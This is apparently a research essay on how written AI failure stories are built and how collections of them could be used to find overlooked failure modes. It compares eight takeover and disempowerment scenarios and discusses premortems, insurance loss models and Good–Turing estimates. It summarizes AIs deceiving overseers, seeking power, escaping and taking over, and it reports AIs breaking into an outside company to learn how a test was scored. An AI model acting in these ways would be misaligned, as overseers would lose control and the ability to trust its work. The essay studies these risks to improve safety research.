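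That is a useful push for someone who has only general worries, but it could also explain a gap in the stories. People looking back from a disaster will probably think of an event, such as "the committee voted 6–4 to continue", before they think of a condition that holds for centuries, such as "governments listen to people partly because they need their taxes". *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about such conditions, and it identifies them without telling a story.

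Later studies support the premortem better than the 30% figure does, though Collins calls the academic literature thin. In a 2010 study, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. In a 2016 study, Gallop and Bischoff gave teams drawn from 101 program managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The case was real, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. An expert panel scored the answers, and the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that the real project team had missed.

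The torpedo study is encouraging, and it comes closest here to evidence that imagining a failure leads people to discoveries. But a torpedo is a familiar sort of machine, and the panel could compare the answers with what happened, which nobody can do for the loss of human control over AI.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that people who imagined their own failure became less overconfident, but tended to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill and effort. If the same is true of people at AI companies, their failure stories will put too much blame on reckless foreign rivals and too little on their colleagues' bad decisions. *AI 2027* includes plenty of both causes, but its lead author had already left OpenAI, so it may not show what current employees would write.

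### What makes a story worth telling

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that if people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the dangers that make good plots. Bostrom called this *good-story bias*. For example, humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without anything taking its place, may be much likelier than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes repel, but films rarely show it because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He suggested believing a little more in boring scenarios and a little less in dramatic ones. He thought this might raise the estimate of total risk, since there could be many undramatic ways for humanity to die out.

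Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* adds that the bias would remain even if novelists tried hard to be realistic, because a story has to be specific. The author must decide what is behind a door even when the character doesn't know. To show what honest uncertainty would look like, Yudkowsky wrote a parody in which the hero's weapon has a 30% probability of being a titanium sword and a 20% probability of being an ordinary crowbar.

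He also objects to starting the discussion from a film's plot. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has already picked out one very specific future. If each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, it might take 98 bits to single out that future, and only a handful more to make it nearly certain. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to decide which possibilities deserve attention, and a person who borrows the plot skips that step.

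Yudkowsky admits that he did something similar. Someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and only then realized that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of other people's fiction is that it stops readers from using their own imagination. That is a reason to be careful about reading failure stories before writing one, but a weak argument against writing them, and he later co-wrote one himself, the story about Sable.

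Bostrom's paper ends with a scenario stripped of everything that makes a story fun. He describes it as "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments", and it has eleven numbered steps and no characters. In it, machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they evolve very fast. Minds that spend some of their resources on "hobbies", meaning activities that people value but that earn nothing, lose out to minds that don't. A society can protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but then it loses out to societies without the tax. Coordination at the highest level may be the only way to stop this.

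Bostrom also separates losing a share of the resources from losing them outright, which is close to the distinction Kulveit and colleagues drew 23 years later between relative and absolute disempowerment. His eleven steps also closely resemble Alexander's ascended economy. These similarities are one more reason to count the Production Web as an illustration. Far more people know the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom published only a year later, than know the eleven steps, which suggests that good-story bias affects what people remember.

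### Eight failure stories side by side

If the story form shapes what people imagine, failure stories should tend to have agents with aims, a small cast, a visible turning point and a clear ending. The table describes eight well-known failure stories. For *AI 2027*, it covers only the race ending. Other readers might fill in some of the cells differently.

| Story | Cause of harm | AI systems | Speed | Setting | What defenders do | Ending |
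|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Protection without limits, and a lock against repair | Many robots, one central brain | Quick in each town | A small town | Two men attack the brain and fail | People live but may do almost nothing |
| *What failure looks like*, the measurement story (2019) | Goals that are easy to measure | Many | Years | Society in general | Repair the measures, then hand the repairs to machines | People live but decide little |
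| Production Web (2021) | Competition among automated firms | Many | Years | Companies in several countries | Regulate, then relax the rules to keep up | Extinction |
| Flash War (2021) | Threats of total retaliation, and a malfunction | Two | Almost immediate | Two rival militaries | Retaliate | Extinction |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) | AIs that seek approval in hindsight | Many | Years, then a sudden end | Factories and militaries | Penalize each fraud and add cameras | Machines take control |
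| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) | An AI with bad aims | One, in many copies | Two years | An AI company, then the great powers | Fight one another | A few survivors in enclosures |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | AIs with bad aims | Two main ones, then one | About three years | An AI company and two governments | Vote to continue, then trust the AIs | Nearly everyone dies |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Sable story (2025) | An AI with bad aims | One, in many copies | Months or longer | An AI company, then the world | Rely on AI for medical treatment | Extinction |

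The results are mixed. In five of the stories, the harm comes mainly from an AI's aims. Only four have a named main character, human or machine, because Christiano and Critch left characters out. Six have a recognizable turning point, such as a vote, an escape or a malfunction. The exceptions are the measurement story and the Production Web, whose point is that nobody could say when humans lost control.

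The endings are much more uniform. All eight are final, even those by writers who gave up characters and turning points. Everyone or nearly everyone dies in five, and in the other three people survive with no realistic prospect of regaining control.

This is partly a matter of definition, since a failure story has to end in serious harm, but the harm doesn't have to be permanent. An AI failure could kill 100,000 people, bring down two governments and lead to a decade of strict rules, yet none of the eight stories ends that way. The break-ins of July 2026 were far smaller, and were followed by investigations, new monitoring and much embarrassment. A writer whose stories always end in extinction never has to ask what people would learn from a disaster they survive, or whether they would learn the wrong thing. Christiano at least raised the possibility that people would never see a medium-sized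 failure.

The eight stories also leave out other kinds of failure. None has an honest AI whose warning people ignore because earlier AIs lied to them, and none takes place mainly in a poor country. None tells the story Christiano identified as missing in 2021, in which a fairly weak AI takes over because the human world is already falling apart. These absences don't prove much on their own, because eight stories are a small sample and Christiano and Critch wrote two each. But a reader who knew only these stories might underestimate how much was missing, as the people who saw the pruned fault tree did.

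Critch's warning about the default cast of agents also applies to the table. When a story has a villain, the natural response is to fix or contain the villain. Critch swapped the characters and kept the ending to show when that wouldn't help. Two of the table's three plots about a single company's AI would read very differently if the company had ten equally capable competitors, and the AI Futures Project wrote its own version with more competitors.

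### A world that stands still

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a long response to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo copied it to LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* so he could annotate it.

Buterin's main objection is that the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. The race ending depends on biological weapons that kill nearly everyone. But by then the same world has extraordinary medicine and manufacturing, and Buterin thinks people could use them to filter air, kill germs with ultraviolet light, detect new diseases early and produce vaccines fast. He also argues that AI can help programmers find and fix security holes as well as help hackers exploit them, and that people could have their own AI assistants to warn them when somebody is manipulating them.

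He still favors slowing AI down and doesn't argue that it is safe. But the objection changes which other strategies seem sensible. If defense is hopeless, the best option may be for a well-meaning company or country to get far ahead and stay there. That plan is dangerous if defense can work, because it leaves everybody else weaker, and people should instead spread defensive technology as widely as possible.

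The plot of *AI 2027* contains a partial answer. By the time anyone needs the air filters, the AIs are advising the governments and running the factories that would make them. An AI planning an attack would hardly recommend filters, or would make sure they didn't work. An attacker can also choose when to strike and release several diseases at once, whereas the filters have to be in nearly every building beforehand. Installing them in old buildings can take years, even if they are cheap.

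This answer is strongest for defenses that people start building in 2029, and much weaker for those built earlier or in countries where OpenBrain's AI has little influence. It also assumes that the other AIs are too weak or too disloyal to help, which is something the scenario was supposed to work out. So Buterin has found a gap in the scenario, although filling it might only delay the ending.

Stories about attacks can easily leave out the defenses. A writer can tell an attack as a single plot with one actor, but covering the defense would take a paragraph on each of thousands of dull projects by building inspectors, hospital managers and software companies, and most readers would skip them. The AI Futures Project's equilibrium question should catch the omission. In its tabletop exercises, players can ask that question for governments and AI labs, but nobody plays the people who would do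 the defensive work, such as installing ventilation.

In the table, defenders repair measures, penalize fraud and write regulations in the stories about gradual failure, but they do much less in the takeover stories. This may be because a real takeover would leave them little time, but it may also be because a plot about a brilliant machine moves faster if everyone else is slow.

### A failure story from finance

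In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a financial memo from June 2028. In the memo, unemployment in the United States has passed 10% and the stock market has lost more than a third of its value, although none of the AI systems has disobeyed anyone.

Companies have replaced office workers with AI because it's cheaper. The workers who lost their jobs spend less, so other companies sell less. Those companies save money by buying more AI and laying off more people, which reduces spending again. Many of the workers had excellent credit, and banks had lent to them assuming they would stay well paid. The trouble therefore spreads to mortgages that everyone had considered safe.

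The central loop goes back at least to *The Lights in the Tunnel*, a 2009 book in which the software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued that automation could destroy the consumer demand that businesses depend on. Money also stops flowing to workers in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but there Kulveit and colleagues ask who will still have power. Citrini's question is who will still repay their loans, and it leads to a warning sign that none of the eight stories suggests, a rise in late payments among people with high incomes and good credit scores. Under the novelty test, the memo's link between automation and the credit system may be new, though economists have written so much about both that an earlier version could well exist.

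Someone outside AI safety did imagine a somewhat different mechanism, because each profession follows the causal chains it knows. Investment analysts think about who owes money to whom and how one bad loan leads to others, whereas AI researchers think about training and what it might produce by accident.

But the memo shares a weakness with *AI 2027*. When a company saves money by laying off workers, the savings go to customers as lower prices, to shareholders, or to whoever builds the data centers, and they spend some of it. Total spending falls only if they spend a good deal less of it than the workers would have, and if governments and central banks don't make up the difference. They have done so before. In 2020, the United States sent money to most households within about two months of the first pandemic lockdowns. In the memo, politicians are still arguing about relief as the decline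 continues. That could happen, but the plot also depends on it, because quick relief could stop the decline.

The memo differs most from the eight stories in its ending. It describes a severe depression that people might recover from, and it closes by reminding readers that it's still February 2026 and they have time to prepare. Unlike a writer whose story ends with extinction, an investor has to think about what to do after a crash.

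### The people who aren't telling stories

For "Expert views about missing AI narratives" (2022), Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling asked scholars from several disciplines which stories about AI were missing. The participants thought the best-known stories presented either AI as a threat or technology as a quick solution to everything. These stories came mostly from large technology companies, the popular media and science-fiction writers, who represent only some kinds of people and have their own motives. The main gap the scholars saw was in stories about what the technology can really do and what it's like to live with every day.

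The paper is mainly about what the public understands, and interviews with scholars can't show that the missing stories contain overlooked failure mechanisms. The Citrini memo is better evidence for that, but it comes from a profession that easily gets people's attention.

A scandal in the Netherlands gives a better idea of what an everyday story could add. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back, which ruined many of them. It had picked out suspicious claims using a computer system that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

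The software was primitive compared with the AI in *AI 2027*, and harsh laws and officials did much of the damage. But the chain of events differs from the ones in the table. In Christiano's measurement story, things go wrong for a long time because everyone keeps getting good news. The Dutch parents knew at once that something was wrong, and many said so, but officials didn't listen because the system had already marked the people complaining as likely cheats.

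## Using many stories to search for missing failure modes

The Dutch scandal fills one gap in the usual stories. But a writer who finds a new failure mechanism this way can't tell from that story, or any other single story, whether more mechanisms are missing or how many.

A collection of stories can uncover more failure modes if someone plans it as a search. The stories have to differ in ways that matter, and someone has to reduce each one to its mechanism, compare the mechanisms, and estimate how many failure modes are still missing. Most collections, including the AI Vignettes Project's, contain whatever stories their writers chose to write.

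### Planning the variety

The simplest plan is to make a grid of scenarios and write a story for each box. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, builds such a grid from two existing sets of scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek considered artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work) arriving in about 5 years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future. Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Combining the two sets gives nine boxes, some of them for stories that few people would choose to write, such as one in which AI is easy to make safe, arrives in about 5 years, and leads to disaster anyway.

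The number of combinations in a grid grows quickly as features are added. In their study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield used five features of the future, which gave 486 combinations, and they ended up examining most of the features separately. Kilian and colleagues used 14 features, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to forecast each feature, then used a computer to reduce the forecasts to four scenarios.

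That is a sensible way to prepare for the futures experts expect, but it is a poor way to search for overlooked failures, because it discards the combinations nobody forecast, where those failures are more likely to be. Software testers face the same problem with combinations of settings, and often settle for trying every pair of settings at least once. With 14 features of three or four values each, a few dozen well-chosen stories could include every pair. Pairs seem a good place to start, because many of the new links in earlier stories joined two things people had been considering separately.

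Finished stories are hard to compare. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* puts claims from many texts into one table, but some claims are steps in an argument and others are items in a list of safety problems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety group Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Most scenarios had several mechanisms, often with one setting off the next, and the team couldn't consistently separate them, so it classified the scenarios by outcome, such as a war or a pandemic.

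Recording single steps of the form "this leads to that" may be easier than recording whole mechanisms. Two people could do this separately for the same stories and see how often they agree. Once the steps are in a table, someone can join a step from one story to a step from another. In Citrini's memo, AI causes mass layoffs within about two years. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, governments stop listening to citizens once AI companies pay most of the taxes. Together, these steps suggest a story in which a financial crash very quickly makes a government dependent on a few AI companies.

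### Writing catastrophes for someone else to price

The US Treasury already writes failure stories about terrorism. In one it sent to insurers, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The story gives the street corner and the wind direction. Each insurer has to estimate how much money it would lose, even though nothing like this has ever happened in Atlanta.

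In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this repeatedly for AI. They divide catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. People who rely only on what has happened tend to assume that the worst disaster so far is about as bad as disasters get. A new story moves an event from unimagined to imagined before it happens. Events can also happen before anyone imagines them. If it's true that nobody had written about AIs attacking an outside company to learn how a test was scored, that part of the Hugging Face break-in went straight from unimagined to observed.

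The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, writes one detailed catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
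5. It publishes the story and the new figures.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

A story is useful for prevention only if it has at least one turning point where a different action, by a person or a machine, would have averted the loss. In the paper's example, a terrorist uses AI to design a poison and releases it on the New York subway. The authorities could have stopped this by watching for suspicious requests to the AI or by checking laboratories for the ingredients. This requirement is similar to the novelty test's question about remedies, and a story that meets it is worth having even if the underwriters' figures are poor.

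### The loss model and a small example

The model comes from insurance. Suppose N(t) catastrophes happen by time t, and they cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on. The total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Both the number of catastrophes and the loss from each are random. In the simplest version, catastrophes happen at a steady average rate of λ per year, and one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

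For events that have happened, an analyst can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging their costs. The underwriters have to supply both figures for imagined events. The two ways of estimating the yearly loss are then

observed events only: λ_O × ξ_O

observed and imagined events: λ_O × ξ_O + λ_I × ξ_I

where O stands for observed and I for imagined. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which AI failures have caused five large outages in ten years and the agency has written three stories about other kinds of event.

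| Event | Expected number per year | Average cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages (observed) | 0.5 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Port shutdown (imagined) | 0.02 | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Banking failure (imagined) | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Regional war (imagined) | 0.001 | $1,000 billion | $1 billion |

An analyst who counts only the outages expects to lose $1 billion a year, while the combined estimate is $3.4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues consider an analyst who doesn't write stories but has some idea of what they would contain. If this analyst counts a quarter of the imagined losses, the estimate is $1.6 billion, $1.8 billion below the combined estimate.

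That may make the stories look better than they are, because the paper measures the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate rather than the true loss, which nobody knows. If the underwriters made the war ten times too likely, the correct total is $2.5 billion. The speculators' estimate is then $0.9 billion too high, and that of the analyst who wrote no stories is too low by the same amount. The paper adds errors to the imagined losses but assumes that they average out to zero. People tend to think an event is more likely when a story gives a cause for it, so the estimates may well be too high on average.

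### Why the writers shouldn't set the odds

The main reason to keep the writers and underwriters apart is that someone who has spent a month making a catastrophe believable is a poor judge of how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues worry that an anxious group will produce one horrifying story, overestimate its probability, and so persuade a regulator to ban or delay AI. Separate underwriters can read the same story and decide its probability is close to zero.

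The separation probably helps the writers too, because they can leave in a strange step that critics might have talked them out of.

It doesn't fully protect the underwriters, since they still read the vivid version. An agency could check for this by giving some of them only the outcome, such as "an AI failure costs banks more than $100 billion", and the others the whole story. If the second group rates its story as more likely than the first group rates the outcome, the story has distorted somebody's judgment.

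### What the model leaves out

The model is designed to count sudden jumps in loss and leave out slow changes. Christiano's measurement story and *Gradual Disempowerment* are mostly about slow changes, so an agency that followed the model strictly would have no reason to write stories like them. The model also assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely, but attacks often come in bunches after somebody discovers a new weakness. Carpenter and colleagues think the model could handle this with some changes.

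Extinction raises a different problem, because a single guess about its probability could outweigh every other entry in the table. Stix and colleagues priced their costliest scenarios at about $550 trillion. At that price, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds $55 billion to the expected loss, 16 times the total in the example above, while a chance of 1 in a million adds only $0.55 billion. No insurer has the experience to tell those two chances apart.

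Many published stories would also be too vague about the outcome for anyone to estimate its cost. Stix and colleagues could estimate a cost for only 12 of their 40 scenarios for this reason. An agency could fix this by asking its writers to describe the damage in more detail, which most failure stories don't do after an AI takeover.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, because a misaligned AI that knew which catastrophes people had imagined might choose one they hadn't. But keeping them private would make it harder for outsiders to check the work and for other people to prepare. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each failure's mechanism and remedy, but not the details of how people plan to detect it.

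*Dark Speculation* proposes a process and supports it with a model rather than a trial. It says the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to run it. It also takes as given the amount of risk that nobody has imagined, although that is what a searcher most wants to know. Without some idea of that amount, an agency can't judge whether the next story is worth paying for.

### What researchers thought was missing

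For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide the probability among five well-known scenarios and an "other" option. The five included a takeover of the kind described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and both of Christiano's 2019 stories.

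The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but for "other" it was 20%. The averages were 15–18% for the five and 25% for "other". Some researchers described the "other" scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time.

So people who knew the famous stories well thought a fifth to a quarter of the danger lay outside them. This figure covers scenarios missing from the questionnaire, including some that the researchers had imagined and described themselves. Dangers that none of them had thought of would add to it, and people who see an incomplete list of causes usually underestimate how likely the unlisted ones are.

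The definition also covered catastrophes that AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have stopped, and this may have inflated "other". The researchers disagreed widely too. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one of them, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Model Literature Review*, looked at the written work instead. They were members of the alignment team at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and they sorted ten threat models by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. One cause was *specification gaming*, in which an AI exploits a flaw in what its developers reward. The other was *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns a goal that works in training but leads somewhere else in new situations. Their classification comes out like this:

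| Technical cause | Path: an AI seeks power | Path: many systems interact |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 5 | 0 |
| Goal misgeneralization only | 2 | 0 |
| Specification gaming only | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the ten threat models therefore end with a misaligned AI seeking power. One of the eight was Shah's own, which nobody had written up in public before. His model is a small test of what the "other" answers might contain, and the result is a little disappointing because the model fell into the same category as four published ones.

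The empty boxes are more useful. For example, none of the ten stories has many systems whose goals all misgeneralize and cause harm through their interactions. It isn't hard to imagine one in which thousands of companies use assistants built from the same model, a crisis occurs that is unlike anything in its training, and all the assistants make the same mistake at once. Someone may well have written that story since, but a reader of the ten separate summaries could easily fail to notice that it was missing.

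The review covered only misaligned AI, and its figures are now four years old. *Gradual Disempowerment* and Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) have appeared since. In Bales's model, harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth make one another worse until they add up to a catastrophe.

The endings are more varied in the newer count by Stix and colleagues. Of their 12 concrete scenarios, 4 end in extinction, 2 in engineered pandemics and 2 in failures of critical infrastructure. The other 4 are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Extinction is probably overrepresented, because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. Slow disempowerment is missing because the team excluded it.

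Work meant for companies and regulators is narrower. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of agreement: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behavior. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that public risk scenarios tend to cover a single area and usually omit part of the chain from the source of danger to the harm.

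### Estimating the chance of something new

A statistical method can roughly test whether a list of failure modes is complete, using the number of things that have turned up exactly once. I. J. Good developed it from an idea of Alan Turing's while they were breaking German codes in the Second World War.

Suppose a collection of stories mentions failure mechanisms 40 times in all, and 6 of those mentions are of mechanisms that appear nowhere else in the collection. These numbers are invented. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of a new mechanism is

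6 / 40 = 15%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 40 mentions at random. There is a 6 in 40 chance that it was the only mention of its mechanism. If it was, the mechanism would be new to someone who had read only the other 39. If the next mention resembles the ones so far, its chance of describing a new mechanism should be about the same.

The 15% refers to mentions, so it doesn't mean that 15% of the danger is missing. A mechanism that writers rarely think of could be the most dangerous. With only 40 mentions, the true chance could easily be 5% or 30%.

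The method assumes that each mention is an independent draw from the same pool, and authors who read one another's stories break that assumption. Suppose six new authors read the collection, and each retells a different one of the six mechanisms that had appeared only once. There are now 46 mentions and no mechanism appears only once, so the estimate drops from 15% to zero even though nobody has searched anywhere new. Authors can also make the estimate too high by avoiding mechanisms that others have already used, since this leaves more mechanisms with a single mention.

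The answer also depends on what counts as one mechanism. DeepMind's ten threat models show how badly this can go:

- If every combination of cause and path is a mechanism, only one appears once, which gives 10%.
- If causes and paths are counted separately, none appears only once, which gives zero.
- If every difference between authors matters, all ten appear once, which gives 100%.

*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* objects that DeepMind's classification blurs differences between the technical causes in some of the models.

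Outcomes are easier to agree on. Four of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found have an outcome that no other scenario shares, which gives a 33% chance that the next one will have a new outcome. The sample is tiny and the scenario writers have certainly read one another's work, but the figure gives no reason to stop looking for new outcomes.

A planned collection could make the estimate more trustworthy by having groups write before they read anybody else's stories. Language models can't help much with this. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI could write some of the catastrophes, which would certainly cost little, but a model trained on published failure stories is far from an independent author.

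### Ways to widen a collection

In 2021 the alignment researcher Mark Xu wrote nine failure stories that he said were deliberately less realistic. He argued that realistic stories have to combine so many political, technical and economic details that they leave out less probable paths. Each of his stories is a one-paragraph fable that ends with a moral.

In one story, two AIs each promise to destroy the universe unless the other accepts a fair bargain, but they define fairness differently, so the universe is destroyed. In another, a new chip allows models ten times larger just as researchers discover a more efficient design. The resulting model is 100 times as powerful as the previous best, and because companies can swap it in automatically, it is running everywhere before anyone notices that it is subtly misaligned.

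The bargaining fable illustrates a known problem, the "commitment races" that Kokotajlo described in 2019. The chip fable may contain a new causal link. It suggests that companies should suspend automatic replacement when several improvements arrive together, even if each one looks routine.

The fables also take little effort to write, and their morals largely explain how each failure happens. Readers soon added fables of their own. In one, an AI faithfully carries out what most people want and devotes the universe to sports and religion. A forecaster wouldn't spend a year developing that scenario, but it takes only a minute to read and raises a real question about what happens to minorities under an AI that serves the majority.

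Another option is to require writers to come up with alternative stories. In experiments that the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman published in 1995, some people explained one possible outcome of an event and others explained two. Those who explained two were less inclined to think an outcome was likely just because they had explained it. The second outcome had to be plausible for this to work, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first.

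Editors of a collection could therefore ask each writer for a second story with the same ending but a different cause. Someone who has written about a military losing control to a deceptive AI might have to write about it losing control to AIs that obey every order. The experiments measured people's judgments of likelihood, so they don't show that writing a second explanation uncovers more mechanisms. But asking for one would at least produce another story by someone who has already done the background reading.

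Bringing in writers from other fields may help more, as Citrini's memo suggests, and Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams. Hospital managers, union organizers and prison officers know how particular institutions fail. They will probably get the AI wrong, but an AI researcher can correct that after the first draft. The researcher should not be involved before then, or the outsiders will end up writing the story the researcher would have written.

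### Turning one story into a tree

An *event tree* starts with one event and splits wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Engineers draw event trees to find the ways an accident could develop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors by American regulators.

The crisis over Agent-4 in *AI 2027* can be drawn as a small tree of possible events. OpenBrain's monitors either find suspicious signs or don't. If they do, an employee either leaks the memo about them or doesn't. Whether or not it leaks, somebody then decides whether to stop using Agent-4. This gives five paths, and *AI 2027* follows two of them. In two of the other three, the memo never leaks, so the government doesn't learn of the danger or set up an oversight committee, and the company decides alone. Those paths need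 different safeguards, such as a legal duty to report warning signs.

Every tree could also end with a split on the question "Do people recover?" Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even an unprecedented disaster doesn't automatically kill everyone, so an account of extinction also has to explain why survival and recovery fail. Adding this split would produce stories about damaged but surviving societies, which are rare in the best-known failure stories.

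A tree can reveal a path that a storyteller missed, but it can't supply a first event that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues explain that the classical methods assume people can identify most failures in advance, which is often untrue of AI. They also describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from an organized list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, opportunities to act and areas of impact. Assessors work forward from each item to possible harms and backward from the harms to their causes. They also consider how both competence and incompetence could be dangerous. This method searches more evenly than a collection of stories does, but it still depends on having the right list.

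### Stories against lists

An experiment could test whether people find more mechanisms by writing stories or by making lists. The results of the torpedo study favored imagining a failure over brainstorming, but its teams didn't write full stories.

Comparing failure stories directly with lists wouldn't be expensive. An organizer could recruit people with similar knowledge, give them all the same AI system and three hours, and ask half to write failure stories and half to list ways the system could fail. Judges would then apply the novelty test without knowing which group produced each mechanism. Counting every idea would favor the lists, because a person can list 30 ideas in the time it takes to write one decent story. The judges should also check how many ideas explain each step from cause to harm.

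The overlap between the groups would also help estimate how many mechanisms both have missed. Suppose the storytellers find 20 mechanisms, the list makers find 15, and 10 are the same. The list makers have found half of the storytellers' mechanisms. If they also found about half of all the mechanisms, the total is around 30. Together the groups have found 25, so about five are still missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. If both groups know the same famous stories, such as *AI 2027*, their findings will overlap too much, and the estimate of what is missing will be too low.
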